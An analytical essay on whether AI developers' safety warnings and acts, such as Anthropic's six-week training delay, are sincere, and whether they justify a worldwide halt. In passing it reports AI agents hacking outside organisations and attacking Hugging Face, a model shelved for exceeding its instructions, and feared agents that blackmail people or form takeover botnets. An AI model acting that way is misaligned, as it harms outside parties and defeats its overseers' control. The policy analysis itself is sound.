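On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start the initial training of its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports his argument that six weeks is "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

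If Amodei is right that no incident forced the decision, the delay is a better signal than OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic also acted alone, about a month after telling investors that it would not pace development by itself. A company that only wanted praise could have repeated its call for a law and started training on time.

There are reasons to discount it, though. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the training run would have been ready in November. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic sold its shares, so it could not reduce the amount the company raised. That autumn, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier. At that rate, even with six weeks of no progress at all, Anthropic would still have advanced nearly 1.8 times as far in a year as in the year before.

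Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Older models can presumably still help with capability research during the wait, so the sacrifice is small. The wait is also only about a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. The difference makes sense if he thinks a long wait is practical only when rivals have to wait too. Anthropic calls the 14 days an experiment and says it may extend them.

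Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, beyond the dozens it had already moved. That is only about 2% of its staff, but Constantin reports that they include several of its most senior leaders in capability research, whose absence will slow that work disproportionately. The company's new high-security computing clusters and its repair of more than 18,000 security flaws are weak evidence of concern about safety. A stolen model could be dangerous, but Anthropic would want to protect its most valuable property anyway.

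Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the systems that detect misuse, which Amodei says has led to "costly delays". But according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, its most advanced lines. It had released a new version of Opus ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. In its draft prospectus, the company gave a commercial reason for such releases, saying that new models drive usage and revenue, and called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier.

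Anthropic took some of its most burdensome precautions earlier. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei said that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held back their general release until June, and probably gave up a significant part of its lead. During those months, selected partners used the models to improve their computer defences. He also said that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so many legitimate questions that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Zvi accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot through decisions like these, though he thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them.

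The delay of Mythos and the biological filters show concern about what people might do with a model. They are much weaker evidence that Anthropic's leaders fear losing control of one, because an executive could spend heavily on preventing bioterrorism and still consider alignment easy. The six-week delay and the transfer of staff are more relevant evidence that the company means what it says about alignment, even if they cost less.

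### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. A cynic might conclude that the delay was not a sacrifice, since shareholders ended the day richer.

But other news may have raised the shares. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* mentions that MSCI had added Anthropic to some of its stock indexes, which many funds copy, and that an analyst had published a high estimate of Anthropic's revenue. It lists the delay as bad news. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German article for investors, says nobody can prove the essay caused the rise, because the shares had already been recovering for three trading days. Cybersecurity stocks also jumped that day, with Cloudflare up 11.8%. Investors also expected Anthropic to join the Nasdaq-100,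 another index that funds copy, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day*.

A day's price change combines the effects of all this news. Without the delay, the shares might have risen by 10% or by 20%. Comparing Anthropic with similar companies over the same hours could help a little, but the stock had been trading for less than two weeks and had already ranged from $73.85 to $115.10. The price change shows at most that the delay did not frighten investors enough to outweigh everything else.

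Even a perfect estimate of the effect would not settle whether Amodei was sincere, because a costly signal depends on the cost the company expected when it made the decision. If he expected investors to punish the delay, he took a risk even if they ended up approving. But if he expected them to welcome it, perhaps because a safer company seemed less likely to face lawsuits or a shutdown, the delay was partly good business.

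### Lobbying

Calling for regulation also commits a company to little until a legislature is ready to pass some. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote in September that tech companies have a long history of "messaging one thing and then paying their lobbyists" to do the opposite. Axios reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI told Axios that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious AI incidents. This does not really answer Bores, since a company can write its own reporting policy and still oppose outside auditors.

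On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Its two positions could be consistent, because a company can honestly prefer one national law to differing state laws. But Congress had not passed a national law, so defeating a state's audit proposal would leave that state without mandatory audits for now. A company that wanted audits could support the state bills until Congress acted.

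OpenAI's leaders have also been inconsistent about whether a law is needed. Later that month, Ghaffary reported that Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were arguing that AI companies would safely pace development on their own. Punto Informatico notes that Altman and Brockman's November post about limits on superintelligence does not mention laws or intervention by the US government, although Amodei had asked for both hours earlier.

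Anthropic's record is better but mixed. Amodei says the company played a key role in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, at a time when supporting regulation was politically dangerous. If so, the company took a risk to support a rule that would bind it. A critic can reply that Anthropic already published long safety reports, so a law requiring openness about safety was less of a burden on it than on other developers.

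A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which leaked in the autumn of 2026, is harder to defend. According to Calvin, the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very difficult for the government to block a dangerous model. Zvi thought the draft had some strong provisions but was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. By the end of November he was proposing a federal law that would let states set stricter rules, according to *Anthropic-Aktie*, though nobody in Congress had yet sponsored it.

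Calvin also criticised a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the cases of Claude hacking outside organisations were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration" and not as evidence of "misaligned goals". The company later walked this back. The letter does not fit well with either view of the warnings. If Anthropic were only trying to frighten legislators into regulating its competitors, these incidents would have been ideal examples to use, yet it played them down. A company sincerely worried about alignment should also have been slow to rule out misalignment. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic was protecting its reputation, as most companies would.

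### Concern, positioning or both

The table gives a judgement on each of the main acts. "Positioning" here means that commercial or political advantage is enough to explain the act, whether or not the company believed in the danger.

| Act | What the company gave up | Why an indifferent company might do it | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% pledge | Little, because the team got only a fraction | Recruits and publicity | Positioning |
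| Anthropic's 6% of research computing | Some capability research | Customers want reliable models | Both |
| Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause | Some trust | Freedom to keep up with rivals | Both |
| Anthropic's late release of Mythos | Part of its lead | Fear of blame for cyberattacks | Concern, mainly about misuse |
| OpenAI's pauses in training | Weeks of work | Legal and political trouble after the attacks | Both |
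| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned release | The model exceeded its instructions | Both |
| Anthropic's six-week delay and transfer of staff | Time and senior researchers | Goodwill from the public and legislators | Concern |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Very little so far | Support for a law that would bind rivals | Both |
| OpenAI's resistance to state audits | Nothing | Less outside scrutiny | Positioning |
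| Anthropic's support for SB 53 | Political favour | A rule it could easily meet | Both |

Several of these judgements could change with better information. If embedded evaluators confirmed that Anthropic's training run was ready in November, the delay would be stronger evidence of concern. If OpenAI showed that it had spent the promised computing power on alignment after dissolving the team, its pledge would look less like publicity.

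Many of the acts that fit both explanations are what one would expect from executives who believe that the danger is real and that they must stay at the frontier. Such executives would accept a delay of a few weeks, but not one long enough to lose the race. This record is hard to reconcile with the theory that the warnings are only marketing, at least at Anthropic. It is also hard to believe that the same executives expect their next model to cause a catastrophe, since six weeks would be a very short delay if they did.

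## Whether an unsolved problem supports a halt

Suppose the admissions are sincere and correct: nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and building one could cause a catastrophe. A halt still does not follow. Someone can accept all of this and expect researchers to find a solution in time, or expect a halt to collapse and make things worse. The argument needs four more premises:

- Nobody will solve alignment before the dangerous systems arrive.
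- The systems that a halt would stop are the dangerous ones, or lead to them.
- Governments can enforce the halt.
- The halt would leave the world safer than continuing, and safer than slowing down.

Developers' statements are useful evidence for the first two. Governments and rivals would mostly determine whether a halt held and what would happen if it didn't, and an alignment researcher has no special knowledge of those groups.

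### Whether a solution will come in time

The developers' staff disagree about how alignment research is going. Hubinger says Anthropic is not clearly on track, Leike thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable, and Pachocki worries that alignment may not improve fast enough to stay ahead of general intelligence. None of them says when the work will be finished.

Amodei's September essay helps advocates of a halt more than he intended. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models, he says, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

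A halt would also give researchers that time. If they can learn almost endlessly from the models they already have, they don't need new ones to make good use of a pause. The best reply is that later models may fail in ways that current ones do not. Pachocki lends this some support when he says that progress on alignment has usually been intertwined with general progress. For example, chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only after OpenAI had built reasoning models. So the benefits of a halt would probably shrink the longer it lasted, which is a better argument against an indefinite shutdown than against a pause of a year or two.

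### Which systems to stop

A statement that nobody can control a superintelligence directly supports a ban on superintelligence, because both concern the same systems. Halting all frontier training is justified only if the next few models are also dangerous or lead quickly to dangerous ones.

Recursive self-improvement shortens the time between one model and the next. Suppose a company trains a model that can do most of the research needed to build its successor. The successor does the same research faster, and so does the model after that. People might then have only weeks between the last model they can control and the first one they can't, so a government that wanted to prevent the later model would have to stop the earlier one.

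In September 2026 OpenAI's systems had not reached that point. Fortune (2026) reports that, by the company's own figures, more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the research work that staff handed over. People still decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. A ban on superintelligence therefore did not yet require a stop to all training. That might soon change. Amodei wrote in November that AI may before long be able to build its own successor (quoted in the critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*).

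A narrower option is to stop automated AI research and let other training continue. Amodei's September essay says that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all", and "if at all" leaves room for a prohibition. He has so far asked only for a waiting period. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that he likens Anthropic's own 14-day version to the control rod of a nuclear reactor, which restrains the reaction without removing the fuel. A prohibition would face the same difficulty as the waiting period, because somebody has to separate capabilities research from safety research, and each company currently does this for itself.

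Some admissions that don't mention superintelligence still support stopping current training. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Pachocki similarly says that AI can become very dangerous once it surpasses people at enough things, even if not at everything. A ban with a threshold as high as ControlAI's could fail to cover such a swarm. But a botnet would be far less harmful than extinction, and a government might reasonably try stricter containment before a halt.

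### The rivalry with China

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI development, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. He also argued that authoritarian countries would continue even if every company in the democratic countries stopped, and he could see no way to persuade them to stop or to enforce an agreement.

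By September he was asking for a substantial slowdown himself. He had new reasons, and a slowdown requires less of China than a halt does. But within eight months he had adopted half of what he had called untenable, so his judgement of what is politically possible can change.

Bessent takes the objection further than Amodei. Axios reports him as saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". ControlAI replies that nobody can control a superintelligence, so people lose control whichever country builds it first, and only the superintelligence wins the race. This reply is strong for anyone who accepts the developers' admissions, because there is no benefit in being first to build something uncontrollable. It does not work for systems just below superintelligence, which a government could still control and use against its enemies. Bessent may well have those systems in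 mind.

The other reply is that most advocates do not want the United States to stop alone. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, satirises this confusion in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a mutual, enforceable agreement with China and an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause. The supporter argues that China would gain more from a pause than America because it is behind. He says each country could monitor the other's data centres, which would be less intrusive than past monitoring of nuclear weapons. The two governments could agree in advance on a red line that would start the pause and on the safety evidence that would end it. People could keep using existing chatbots during the pause.

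Sceptics doubt that anyone could check compliance. *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a polemic against the July letter, argues that AI progress gives off no gases for satellites to detect and that inspectors could not cover a country as large and closed as China, so an agreement would in practice slow only the United States. Amodei has a milder version of this concern. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that he thinks any agreement with an authoritarian government must deal with the risk of secret non-compliance.

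Training frontier models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and both are hard to hide. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that tracking computing power and energy use "could go a long way" towards making an international inspectorate workable. Anthropic says that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power, partly because of American export controls. If governments can keep chips from a rival, they can presumably also count them, and it is hard to see how export controls could work if the technology were too simple to stop.

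Inspectors would need to know what chips were doing as well as how many there were, because the same data centre can serve customers or train a new model. A chip count would also fall short because better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given capability requires. However, Pachocki says in his essay that meaningful progress in algorithms tends to go with access to computing power, so a limit on large training runs might also slow the discovery of algorithms that would weaken it.

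The political evidence is discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Both governments refused a proposal much weaker than a halt. Later that month they did agree to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but this is far less than mutual inspection of data centres.

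The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. The most feasible is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. A halt would give up more, so governments would probably be slower to accept one. But it might be easier to verify than a speed limit, because any large new training run would be a violation and inspectors would not have to measure how fast a company was improving its models.

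### Defence against other people's AI

Pachocki says the strongest argument he knows for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems. He expects some agents to pursue their own objectives and to trick, bargain with or blackmail people. Defenders will therefore need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act and invent new kinds of protection.

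An effective worldwide halt would remove much of this need, because attackers would have no smarter models either. Pachocki says there is now a narrow window to use the best available models to tighten the security of critical systems. That work can go ahead during a halt on new training, and the halt would keep the window open longer. The plan also depends on *aligned* AI. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody can yet rely on alignment holding as models get more capable, so a rushed defensive model might itself become a threat.

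Pachocki's argument is much stronger against a halt that some groups evade. If one country or criminal group trained in secret while everyone else obeyed, the defenders would fall behind. Anyone who proposes a halt therefore needs a plan for dealing with cheating, which might include letting a closely supervised project continue to build defences. Pachocki also warns that defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

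### Benefits, and the belief that safety is possible

Amodei also objects that a halt would be undesirable even if governments could arrange one. He writes that his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* made a similar argument in early 2023, saying that because the potential benefits of AGI were so great, it was neither possible nor desirable "for society to stop its development forever".

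Few advocates of a pause ask for a permanent one. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of AI researchers, addresses the fear of permanence in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low, because people are unlikely to forget about a technology this valuable. She compares the worry to that of a man on fire who does not want anyone to put him out in case he can never get warm again. She also admits that the disagreement feels strange enough that she may be missing something. The comparison leaves out that even a delay of a few years is permanent for someone who dies during it, and that loss should be weighed alongside the risk to everyone else.

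Amodei also believes that AI can be built safely. In his November essay, he rejects the view of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He says the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices can make it very small. This is a fair objection to treating his 25% as fixed, but it does not favour continuing, because stopping is also a choice that would change the risk. The outcome also depends on the choices of every company at the frontier, including the least careful one. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain why he thinks safe development is possible.

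### Believing half of what a developer says

Campaigners who quote Amodei on the danger usually leave out that he opposes a halt. Opponents of a halt could accuse them of quoting him selectively, and ask why they ignore his conclusion if they consider him a reliable witness.

A reader can consistently believe one statement by a witness and doubt another. A developer that admits alignment is unsolved may lose customers, investors or its freedom to operate, while its claim that development should continue protects its business. The Supreme Court applies the same principle to mixed confessions, giving special credit only to the damaging half. The two claims also require different knowledge. Pachocki knows whether OpenAI's monitoring is getting worse, but neither he nor Amodei is an expert on what agreement the Chinese government would sign.

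People outside the companies also support the claim about danger. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, notes that 72% of the researchers in Grace's latest survey, most of them academics, wanted more priority for AI safety research. A halt has much less support in the same survey, where only about a third preferred slower progress. Campaigners can therefore argue that the danger is real almost as well without citing the developers, but they cannot claim a consensus for a halt among other AI researchers.

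The argument from self-interest also has limits. As the section on motives showed, warnings do not always hurt a company much, and opposing a pause does not always help it. In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. The blogger Manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, found this "pretty convenient", since competitors would stop while Anthropic's billions in revenue continued. If a pause would benefit a market leader, it is harder to attribute Amodei's rejection of one to greed, and critics need to say which policy they think serves him.

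A person's interests also don't determine whether his argument is sound. Even readers who distrust Amodei can examine his claim that China would continue, and advocates of a halt have to answer it. Advocates who quote him should also tell readers what he concluded. They can fairly write, "Amodei gives a 25% chance of disaster and still opposes a pause; here is why he is wrong about the pause." Quoting only the percentage in a leaflet that demands a halt suggests that he supports one. Opponents of a halt are similarly misleading if they quote his confidence that AI can be safe and omit the 25%.

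### What would make a developer stop

Amodei says Anthropic would stop "if we ever came to believe differently" about whether AI can be built safely. Anthropic judges whether that condition has been met, and Amodei does not say what evidence would persuade it. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find out that it was wrong.

The condition's wording makes a change of mind unlikely, because it is very hard to show that something is impossible. After each accident a company can conclude that it made a mistake and will do better next time, and it may be right each time. The condition is also the wrong test, since safe development could be possible in principle while Anthropic, under pressure from its competitors, was failing to achieve it. The evidence might also come too late, since Anthropic itself said in 2023 that a world in which alignment is hopeless could look fine until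 very powerful systems exist.

OpenAI's conditions have the same weakness. Pachocki says the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but OpenAI decides what is needed. In their November proposal for shared standards, Altman and Brockman concede that interpreting such standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". Most regulation requires judgment too, so it matters that the person judging does not own shares in the company.

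*Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic's training delay ends when Anthropic itself is satisfied. Embedded evaluators could fix part of this problem if they had the employee-like access that both companies have promised. Mowshowitz reports that it has so far fallen short, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

A condition that outsiders could rely on would specify a result that anyone with access can check, such as a monitor missing more than a stated share of planted misbehaviour, and a judge with no stake in the answer. Training would stop unless the company passed. Amodei's proposals for legislation come much closer to this than his promise does. The Associated Press reports that he wants to stop companies from training or releasing models above certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match. Such a law would require Anthropic to show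 that it had made those improvements, whereas his promise lets Anthropic continue until it persuades itself that safety is impossible.

### A worked example

Whether a halt is a good bet depends on how likely it is to work and on what happens if it doesn't. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 25% if development continues, 5% under an effective worldwide halt, and 27% if governments try a halt and fail. Failure is slightly worse than continuing because the careful developers will have lost time to the careless ones. If p is the chance that the halt works, trying it gives a risk of

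5p + 27(1 − p) = 27 − 22p

in percentage points. This is below 25 when p is more than 2/22, or about 9%. On these numbers a halt is worth trying even if it will probably fail.

Attempting a halt also has downsides, such as delayed medicines and lost income. Suppose a government considers these as bad as four more percentage points of risk. The attempt is then worthwhile only if 27 − 22p + 4 < 25, so p must be more than 6/22, or about 27%. This assumes that the downsides occur in full even if the halt fails. If they occur only when the halt works, which is when most of the delay would happen, the threshold falls to about 11%.

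Small changes to the other numbers make a large difference:

| Case | Risk if development continues | Risk if the halt works | Risk if the halt fails | Chance of success needed | Chance needed with a cost of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 25% | 5% | 27% | 9% | 27% |
| Failure puts careless developers far ahead | 25% | 5% | 35% | 33% | 47% |
| Training resumes quickly if others don't join | 25% | 5% | 25.5% | 2% | 22% |
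| The halt works but researchers learn little from it | 25% | 18% | 27% | 22% | 67% |
| AI is more dangerous in every case | 50% | 45% | 60% | 67% | 93% |

The admitted risk is twice as high in the last row as in the first, but the case for a halt is much weaker because the halt removes so little of the danger. A developer's high estimate of the risk of catastrophe is therefore not enough to decide whether a halt is justified. That also depends on the other columns, which developers rarely discuss.

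Comparing a halt only with continuing may also overstate the case for a halt. If a coordinated slowdown would reduce the risk to 18%, including the chance that the slowdown fails, a halt must bring the risk below 18%. To do that, it needs a more than 41% chance of success, before counting any extra drawbacks.

Advocates of a halt disagree about the risk if they fail to get one. In "Against SURA" (short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), Alexander argues against asking careful companies, employees and countries to stop regardless of what their rivals do. He supports a global pause but thinks it will probably not happen, in which case the world will need careful people inside the leading companies and will be in more danger if they have all resigned. Mowshowitz replies, in "Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused", that anyone helping to build something that might kill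 everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that resignations accompanied by public warnings obviously work. After Coxon's resignation it is hard to deny that they get attention, but it is much less clear that they make an agreement more likely.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) suggests how a company could lose less if its pause fails. The company stops its capability research, invites others to join, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. This is the third case in the table. The company keeps its people and revenue but loses some months. Irving admits that it would have to judge whether its pause was influencing anyone from ambiguous evidence, of a kind companies don't usually act on. With rivals only a few months behind, it would also have to judge quickly.

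### The burden of proof

Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, so much depends on who has the burden of proof. Aircraft manufacturers have to show regulators that a design is safe before it can carry passengers, and nobody has to prove that it will crash to keep it grounded. In the United States, a company needs a permit before it starts building a nuclear reactor. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, told the Associated Press that people don't tolerate airline crashes, "but we do tolerate significant AI failures". Amodei accepts part of the comparison in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he uses aeroplanes to argue for mandatory testing, with a power to block releases.

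If AI developers had to show that their systems were safe, as aircraft manufacturers do, their admissions would be close to decisive. A manufacturer that told the regulator it had no method for controlling its aircraft would not get a certificate, even if it hoped to find one. Grace defends a similar default for AI, arguing that the harm from too much regulation is minuscule compared with the harm from too little.

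Aircraft certification is an imperfect comparison. Aviation regulators have agreed tests, but nobody yet knows what evidence would show that a superintelligence was safe. A licensing rule would therefore act as a ban until someone found out, and its supporters should say so. Test pilots can also fly a prototype before certification with little danger to anyone else, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in an internal evaluation, so an AI licence required only at release could come too late. Reactor licensing is a better model in this respect because it requires a permit before construction.

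The most important difference is what happens after a refusal. When a regulator refuses to certify an unsafe aircraft, passengers take another one, and an unsafe aircraft in a distant country mainly endangers the people on it. Refusing a licence to an American developer does not protect Americans from a superintelligence that someone else builds. A national licensing system can require developers to prove that their models are safe, but it gives no evidence that other countries will stop. Advocates of a worldwide halt would still have to show that its chance of success is high enough.
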